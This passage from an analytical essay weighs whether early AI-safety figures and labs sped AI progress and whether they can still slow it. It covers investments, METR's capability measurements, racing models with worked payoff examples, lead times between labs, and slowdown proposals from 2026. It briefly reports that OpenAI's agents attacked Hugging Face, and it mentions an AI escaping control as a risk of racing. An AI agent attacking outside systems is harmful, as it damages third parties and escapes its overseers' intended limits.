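Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, a spokesperson told the *New York Times*. Their foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include AI safety.

Bankman-Fried was right to invest in Anthropic, but he still lost his fortune. FTX collapsed in 2022, and he later went to prison for fraud. In 2024 FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion, when Anthropic was worth roughly $18 billion. At the offer price Anthropic was worth about 60 times as much, although new shares issued in the meantime would have reduced FTX's portion. Like the merchant who bought cotton land on credit, FTX foresaw the rise in price but had to sell before it happened.

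Other people have tried to profit from forecasts of AI without founding an AI company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's safety team, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was coming. He then started an investment fund of the same name. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47 percent after fees in half a year. Performance figures for private funds usually come from people close to them, and half a year is too short to show whether the gains came from foresight or luck.

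These profits can pay for a great deal of safety work, but they also give the people who do that work a financial stake in the companies they study. A safety charity that hopes for donations from Anthropic's employees stands to receive more if Anthropic's share price rises. Takvim reports that some employees have already invited charities to the company's offices. A pledge to give shares away does not remove this stake, because the shares still need to be worth something when the charity receives them.

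### Does founding a company count as capability work?

Christiano's estimate of the harm from safety research, like other such estimates, counts what researchers do in a typical month. In a 2026 forum discussion, one critic said these estimates leave out the most important effect. OpenAI and Anthropic had produced a large part of the decade's progress, and both had close ties to safety researchers. If helping to create them counts as capability work, the critic argued, the safety community did a very significant fraction of all such work.

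Another participant accepted much of this about the past but expected a smaller effect in the future. When almost nobody believed in AGI, safety researchers were a small part of the AI field but a large share of the people who took AGI seriously, so they ended up helping to start AGI companies. Today many researchers at the leading companies take AGI seriously, so persuading one more friend to work on AI safety should make much less difference.

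The critic replied that people who believe in AGI because it has become respectable are less likely to work out what comes next. In the critic's view, Anthropic caught up from far behind partly because its staff took seriously the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus by the blogger thezvi, finds that recursive self-improvement is now its core business plan. This fits the critic's explanation, but good engineering and a head start from OpenAI could also explain much of Anthropic's rise.

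Much of the progress would probably have happened anyway. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system Sutskever helped build, depended on graphics chips made for video games and a huge collection of labelled pictures. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017. The safety community supplied none of this. Google and Facebook also had AI laboratories before OpenAI existed, and Sutskever was working at Google when OpenAI recruited him.

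Other founders might have come later, however, and the length of that delay determines the counterfactual speed-up. Suppose a new company makes the whole field progress 20 percent faster for five years. It then adds a year of ordinary progress. If someone else would have founded a similar company 18 months later, the first founders are responsible only for the extra progress in those 18 months:

20% × 18 months = 3.6 months

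If half the company's staff and money would otherwise have gone to rival AI companies, the speed-up falls to about 1.8 months. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a few months would still be far more than the few days Christiano guessed for his own research at OpenAI. The critic is therefore right to count the founding of companies, even if the critic's estimate of its share is too high.

The people who would otherwise have led the field might also have been worse. One commenter had expected AGI to come from the finance industry or an ordinary technology company, and thought DeepMind and OpenAI were a clear improvement. Another defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that he had also helped create the field of AI safety. A slower arrival of AGI would be worth much less if hardly anyone used the extra time to work on safety.

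### Do METR's measurements attract investment?

The same critic thought that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, was also speeding up AI more than its founder, Beth Barnes, realised. METR's best-known measure is the length of task that an AI system can complete in half of its attempts, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, systems that could manage a one-hour task would manage a 16-hour task 28 months later. Such a forecast can help investors decide when to buy, as well as helping governments prepare.

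METR's figures may persuade investors more than a company's own claims, because METR has no product to sell. But investors had other evidence of progress. Anthropic's revenue grew about ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025. Aschenbrenner had already extrapolated from trends in computing power and performance nine months before METR published its graph. METR also publishes results unfavorable to AI companies, such as a 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools.

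Researchers could test part of the critic's claim by checking whether the share prices of AI companies and chipmakers move more than usual on days when METR publishes. This would miss the private investors who provided most of the early money, because they take months to decide. They would be harder to study, but records of how they justified their decisions might show whether METR's graph changed any of them. Without such evidence, the claim remains plausible but unquantified.

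### The founders' case for being at the frontier

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained why it builds the systems it fears. It expected rapid progress to continue because developers kept using more computing power and results kept improving predictably. Nobody knew how to make very powerful systems reliably safe. Anthropic thought that safety researchers would learn most from experiments, that some dangers might appear only in large models, and that some safety methods worked only on such models. A safety organisation would therefore need its own frontier models.

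Anthropic admitted in the essay that this could speed up AI. It said that it generally did not publish capability research for that reason, and that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. If safety turned out to be impossible, the company saw its role as collecting the evidence and raising the alarm.

The claim that safety research needs large models is only partly right, since researchers can often do the core of their work on weaker ones. Delaying Claude was a real sacrifice for Anthropic, because it might have reached the public before ChatGPT. The delay ended in March 2023, when Anthropic released Claude less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

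Even if access to frontier models helps safety research, founding another company is worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds the cost of the extra competition. Suppose that AGI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if a careful company develops it first and a 20 percent risk if a careless one does. Without the new company, the chance that a careful developer comes first is 30 percent:

30% × 10% + 70% × 20% = 17%

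If the new company raises that chance to 50 percent, the risk falls to 15 percent. But if its arrival also makes everyone hurry, adding three percentage points to the risk from every developer, the total rises to 18 percent. The founders' case therefore depends on whether a careful company would reduce the risk more by changing who wins than it would increase the risk by worsening the race. Anthropic's founders clearly believed it would, and so did OpenAI's when they set out to overtake Google.

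Amodei repeated the case when Anthropic sold its shares. In a message quoted by the Hindustan Times, he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. Anthropic's structure gives the founders some protection from that pressure. They share a special class of stock with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and each can sell or give away 98 percent of their own shares before losing a say in how those votes are cast. A separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders therefore can't force the founders to release a model.

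### How money and rivalry changed their aims

Each company became more like the commercial rivals it had meant to improve on. DeepMind's founders sold it to Google. OpenAI began with no need to make money for investors, but took $1 billion from Microsoft four years later. Anthropic once held back its best model, but has since dropped a promise to pause development when it lacks adequate safeguards.

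Some of these changes have an innocent explanation. Large models turned out to be very expensive, and an organisation that studies them has to pay for them. Musk told OpenAI's leaders in 2018 that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and they needed billions a year. A nonprofit that refused to change might have kept its aims but lost any influence over the technology. But the same reasoning can justify almost any compromise, since a company can always say it has to stay ahead to do good later.

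Anthropic's prospectus gives critics more recent evidence. According to thezvi, it mentions the danger of human extinction only briefly and plays down what Anthropic would give up for safety. It also claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. A prospectus is a legal document for investors and may not reflect the founders' private views, but it does describe a plan they expect investors to fund. In September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic released its next model, Opus 5.5, later that month. The release did not break a promise, because he had asked for a slowdown that would apply to everyone, but it does show that Anthropic was unwilling to slow down before its rivals did.

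The founders' voting power also does not free them from the company's contracts. By the Tech Portal's figures, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale, so it could survive a pause of some months. But its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate, so Anthropic can meet them only if it grows much larger, and a long pause would threaten that growth.

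## Whether an early group can set the pace once others have joined

Anthropic's contracts make a long pause expensive, and its rivals limit what it could achieve. A company that stops while it is ahead delays the most capable AI only until somebody else builds it, so its ability to control the pace alone depends on the size of its lead.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one capability score. It uses this score to compare closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

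Other measurements give different lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate of about three months, from October 2025, and a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability a year later. Using another index, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored nine points higher, and nobody could know how long GLM's developer would take to gain those points. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the true gap may be almost twice what the public ones show. It also warns that outside hosting services may run open models badly in private tests, which would exaggerate the gap.

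The leading companies are closer to one another. By the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's table, the top position passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google in February 2026 and to OpenAI again in March. In the last three changes, the new leader was ahead by about one point, well within the uncertainty of the scores. However, a company can have a lead that isn't visible from release dates. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so.

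Take a developer that is four months ahead of a rival working at the same speed. If it stops in June, just short of a dangerous capability, the rival gets there in October, however much longer the developer waits. The pause has delayed the capability by four months at most. More generally:

longest useful pause = (lead − progress that leaks) ÷ rival's speed

The rival's speed is relative to the developer's normal speed. If the rival copies or steals work worth a month of progress, it catches up after three months. If it also works 25 percent faster, it catches up after 2.4 months.

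Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and usually lead Chinese developers by no more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. If he is right, no American company could hold back the others for long, but all of them together could slow down for somewhat longer before a Chinese developer caught up.

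### Why more competitors can mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models what happens as more companies join the race. Each company divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe harms every company, whichever one causes it. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, each puts a larger share of its own into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

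When more companies are racing, extra speed raises a company's chance of winning by a larger proportion, so each company gives up more safety to get it. In a simplified example, each company's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. If one of two equal companies becomes 10 percent faster, its chance rises from 50 to 52.4 percent, a relative gain of about 5 percent. With ten equal companies, the same speedup raises one company's chance from 10 to 10.9 percent, a relative gain of about 9 percent.

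The model also has a critical number of companies. Below it, a company that achieves AGI can expect to gain from it. Above it, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the companies race anyway. With made-up numbers, let AGI be worth 100 to the winner, let a catastrophe cost every company 100, and let the risk of catastrophe be 60 percent. The winner's expected payoff is:

40% × 100 − 60% × 100 = −20

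All the companies would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a company that drops out gives up the prize and still faces a 60 percent risk of catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −60. If it stays in and has a one-in-five chance of winning, its expected payoff is −52. Dropping out would be better only if it reduced the risk of catastrophe to below 52 percent.

UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that one company can sometimes improve this outcome by credibly committing to go more slowly. Its competitors then have less reason to hurry, so they slow down too. The model could also explain why company leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in AI. They may want to go more slowly, but only if a rule also slows their rivals.

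In the model, giving companies more resources always brings AGI closer. When there are few companies, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety. Above the critical number of companies, it makes AGI more dangerous. A government that restricts access to chips could therefore reduce safety if only a few companies are racing.

The prediction about newcomers is based on a model in which they divide a fixed pool of resources. Real newcomers also attract money that would not otherwise have gone into AI. Some of the $141.1 billion that Anthropic raised before its share sale might have gone to its rivals, but probably not all of it. A real newcomer may therefore speed up the industry more than predicted.

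### When holding back makes sense

*Against racing to AGI* examines a similar problem between countries. It presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Higher payoff numbers are better, and only their order matters.

| | Country B holds back | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| Country A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
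| Country A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

The paper argues that these payoffs make racing look too attractive. Even the winner could suffer if its AI escapes control, if someone misuses it, or if a frightened rival starts a war to stop it. The paper also doubts that the first country to build AGI could dominate all the others. As an illustration, let these arguments lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, and for racing together from 2 to 1. A country then does best to hold back if its rival holds back, and to race if its rival races. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back:

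expected payoff from holding back = 3p

expected payoff from racing = 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is better for a country whenever *p*, the probability it assigns to its rival holding back, is above 50 percent.

If a rival is sure to race, restraint makes sense only if racing too would leave a country worse off than losing, which would mean a payoff below 0 when both race. The paper does not claim that the payoff is that low. It accepts that racing may be justified when the opponent is certain to race, but argues that such certainty is implausible. It also argues that countries can change each other's choices through cooperation or deterrence, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race.

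In both this argument and the Chicago model, restraint works much better when rivals respond to it. They can respond only if they know about it and believe it will last, which is hard when a company can change its plans in private.

### What the calls for a slowdown have changed

Anthropic had promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. It weakened that promise in February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. Anthropic still delayed some work later that year, but rivals could no longer treat a pause as a firm commitment.

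In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) linked to the letter and used its title to name his own goal. The letter may have influenced him, but he gave two other reasons for calling for a slowdown: that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

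Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second needed government support because some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult.

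Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models were then too weak to show the failures that mattered, so he saw little use for the extra time. Christiano had made a similar argument in defence of RLHF. By September 2026, Amodei thought there were models strong enough to show those failures, and that another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

The heads of other companies disagreed about the need to slow down. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reported that Altman supported slowing down and promised to admit evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

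Outsiders have since learned more about Anthropic's speed, but the company has not obviously slowed down. It let METR review internal data and interview staff, and METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported this on 5 November, less than two months after Amodei's essay.

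Governments also acted, but they did not limit the pace of AI development. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, described it as voluntary, with provisions for internal controls and an outside auditor. Companies can ignore it without breaking the law. The United States and China also agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The agreement could help them respond to an accident, but it does not require either country to slow down.

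On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* requiring risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators. It would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI, and how far capabilities could advance without matching progress in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, but could use it for safety work during that time. Regulators could block a company from training, releasing or internally using a model if the risk was unacceptable.

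If the waiting period stopped all progress, it would use up between a sixth and a half of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers. The true loss would be smaller because companies could keep working with older models. But they would have to wait again each time they built a much more capable model, so the losses could add up.

The most concrete change was a delay at Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Anyone who copied the weights, which are the model's parameters, would have the model itself. Even a company that cares only about its lead would benefit from a six-week delay if the delay prevented a theft that would give a rival two months of progress.

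Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Diario TI adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow. Amodei presented these measures as experiments and did not promise to make them permanent.

techtrenches.dev objects that outsiders cannot check the delay, because they never saw the original training schedule and will not see when training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the newsletter accepts that something moved. But the company released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so customers may not have noticed any slowdown. Outside evaluators could help to settle such doubts if companies let them see training schedules and report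 what they find.

Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. The shares had fallen the week before, and index funds had to buy them that day because Anthropic was joining a major stock index, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay.

OpenAI made its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Developers could relax these limits as safety improves. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) says that OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, which falls to 4 if the model improves to one in four.

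Perplexity is easy to measure on a fixed text, but it can miss important gains. RLHF made GPT-3 far more useful without teaching it to predict web text better, so a limit on perplexity alone would have missed that change. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests and has decided to publish its progress on it. The company also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". The Chicago model describes this difficulty.

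### What researchers can do from inside

Researchers can also put pressure on their own companies, because they are hard to replace. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay from early 2025 by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, repeats one specialist's guess that only about 100 people knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The number had since grown, but the best researchers could still earn $5 million a year or more. Staff at AI companies have opposed military contracts and demanded protection for whistleblowers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, in 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. This showed that staff could overrule a board, though they used that power to bring him back rather than to slow the company down.

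A threat to resign works best when many people make it together. If a company has 25 specialists and needs 20 of them to train its next model, the first five resignations won't stop training, but a sixth will stop it until the company finds a replacement. Each person gives up less by signing a letter than by resigning, and the letter can show them how many colleagues agree.

Even successful resignations may not slow the field. If the six specialists join a rival, its work speeds up while their old company's slows down. If they start a company, they may make the industry more careful by example, but in the Chicago model another competitor leads everyone to spend less on safety. Anthropic's founders took this risk when they left OpenAI. Researchers who stay and refuse only certain kinds of work avoid that risk, though their employer may give the work to someone else.

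Owners and managers also control the money. Training one model can cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so researchers cannot continue a safer project that the company will not fund. Brookings notes that others have replaced people who resigned because they lacked influence. Many employees also own shares, which a long pause could make less valuable.

Researchers can influence companies they never join. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and Amodei asks those who chose it for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much a practice matters to them because they want to fit in at Anthropic. The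 method depends on companies competing for scarce researchers. If AI takes over more of the research, as METR's findings suggest it is beginning to do, researchers will have less bargaining power.

### Influence without control

The people who took AI's dangers seriously early on now have a large audience. Szilard needed Einstein's signature to reach the president, while Amodei can publish an essay and have newspapers around the world report it the same day. Company leaders can also offer a delay of their own as evidence that they are sincere. But politicians have other reasons to listen. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections and public concern about security and jobs have made safety legislation more likely. The Hugging Face attack also gave people a reason to worry that did not depend on anyone's reputation.

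The leaders gained part of their influence by building the technology they want to slow down. Amodei accepts that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence on other companies' safety practices but "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade, because Anthropic encourages others to race while the safety standards it encourages them to copy are still far too low.

In the earlier example, founding a company brought AI progress forward by 3.6 months. If a law would delay AGI by a year, the founders' influence would have to raise the law's chance of passing by 30 percentage points to offset that speedup on average. A smaller increase might still be worthwhile if safety researchers can do more with a month near the end than with one at the beginning, as both Christiano and Amodei believe.

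There is stronger evidence that the early group can no longer slow AI down alone than that its influence will bring about a slowdown. A company that leads by a few months can delay a capability by only a few months. The waiting period and capability thresholds that Amodei wants are still proposals. He accepts that voluntary restraint is not enough, because one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone.

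It is less clear that the group ever had this power. When Hassabis and his colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010, they had few rivals but no dangerous system to hold back. If they had stopped then, the delay would have depended on how soon somebody else took up the idea. By the time the companies had systems that alarmed their own leaders, several companies could build such systems.
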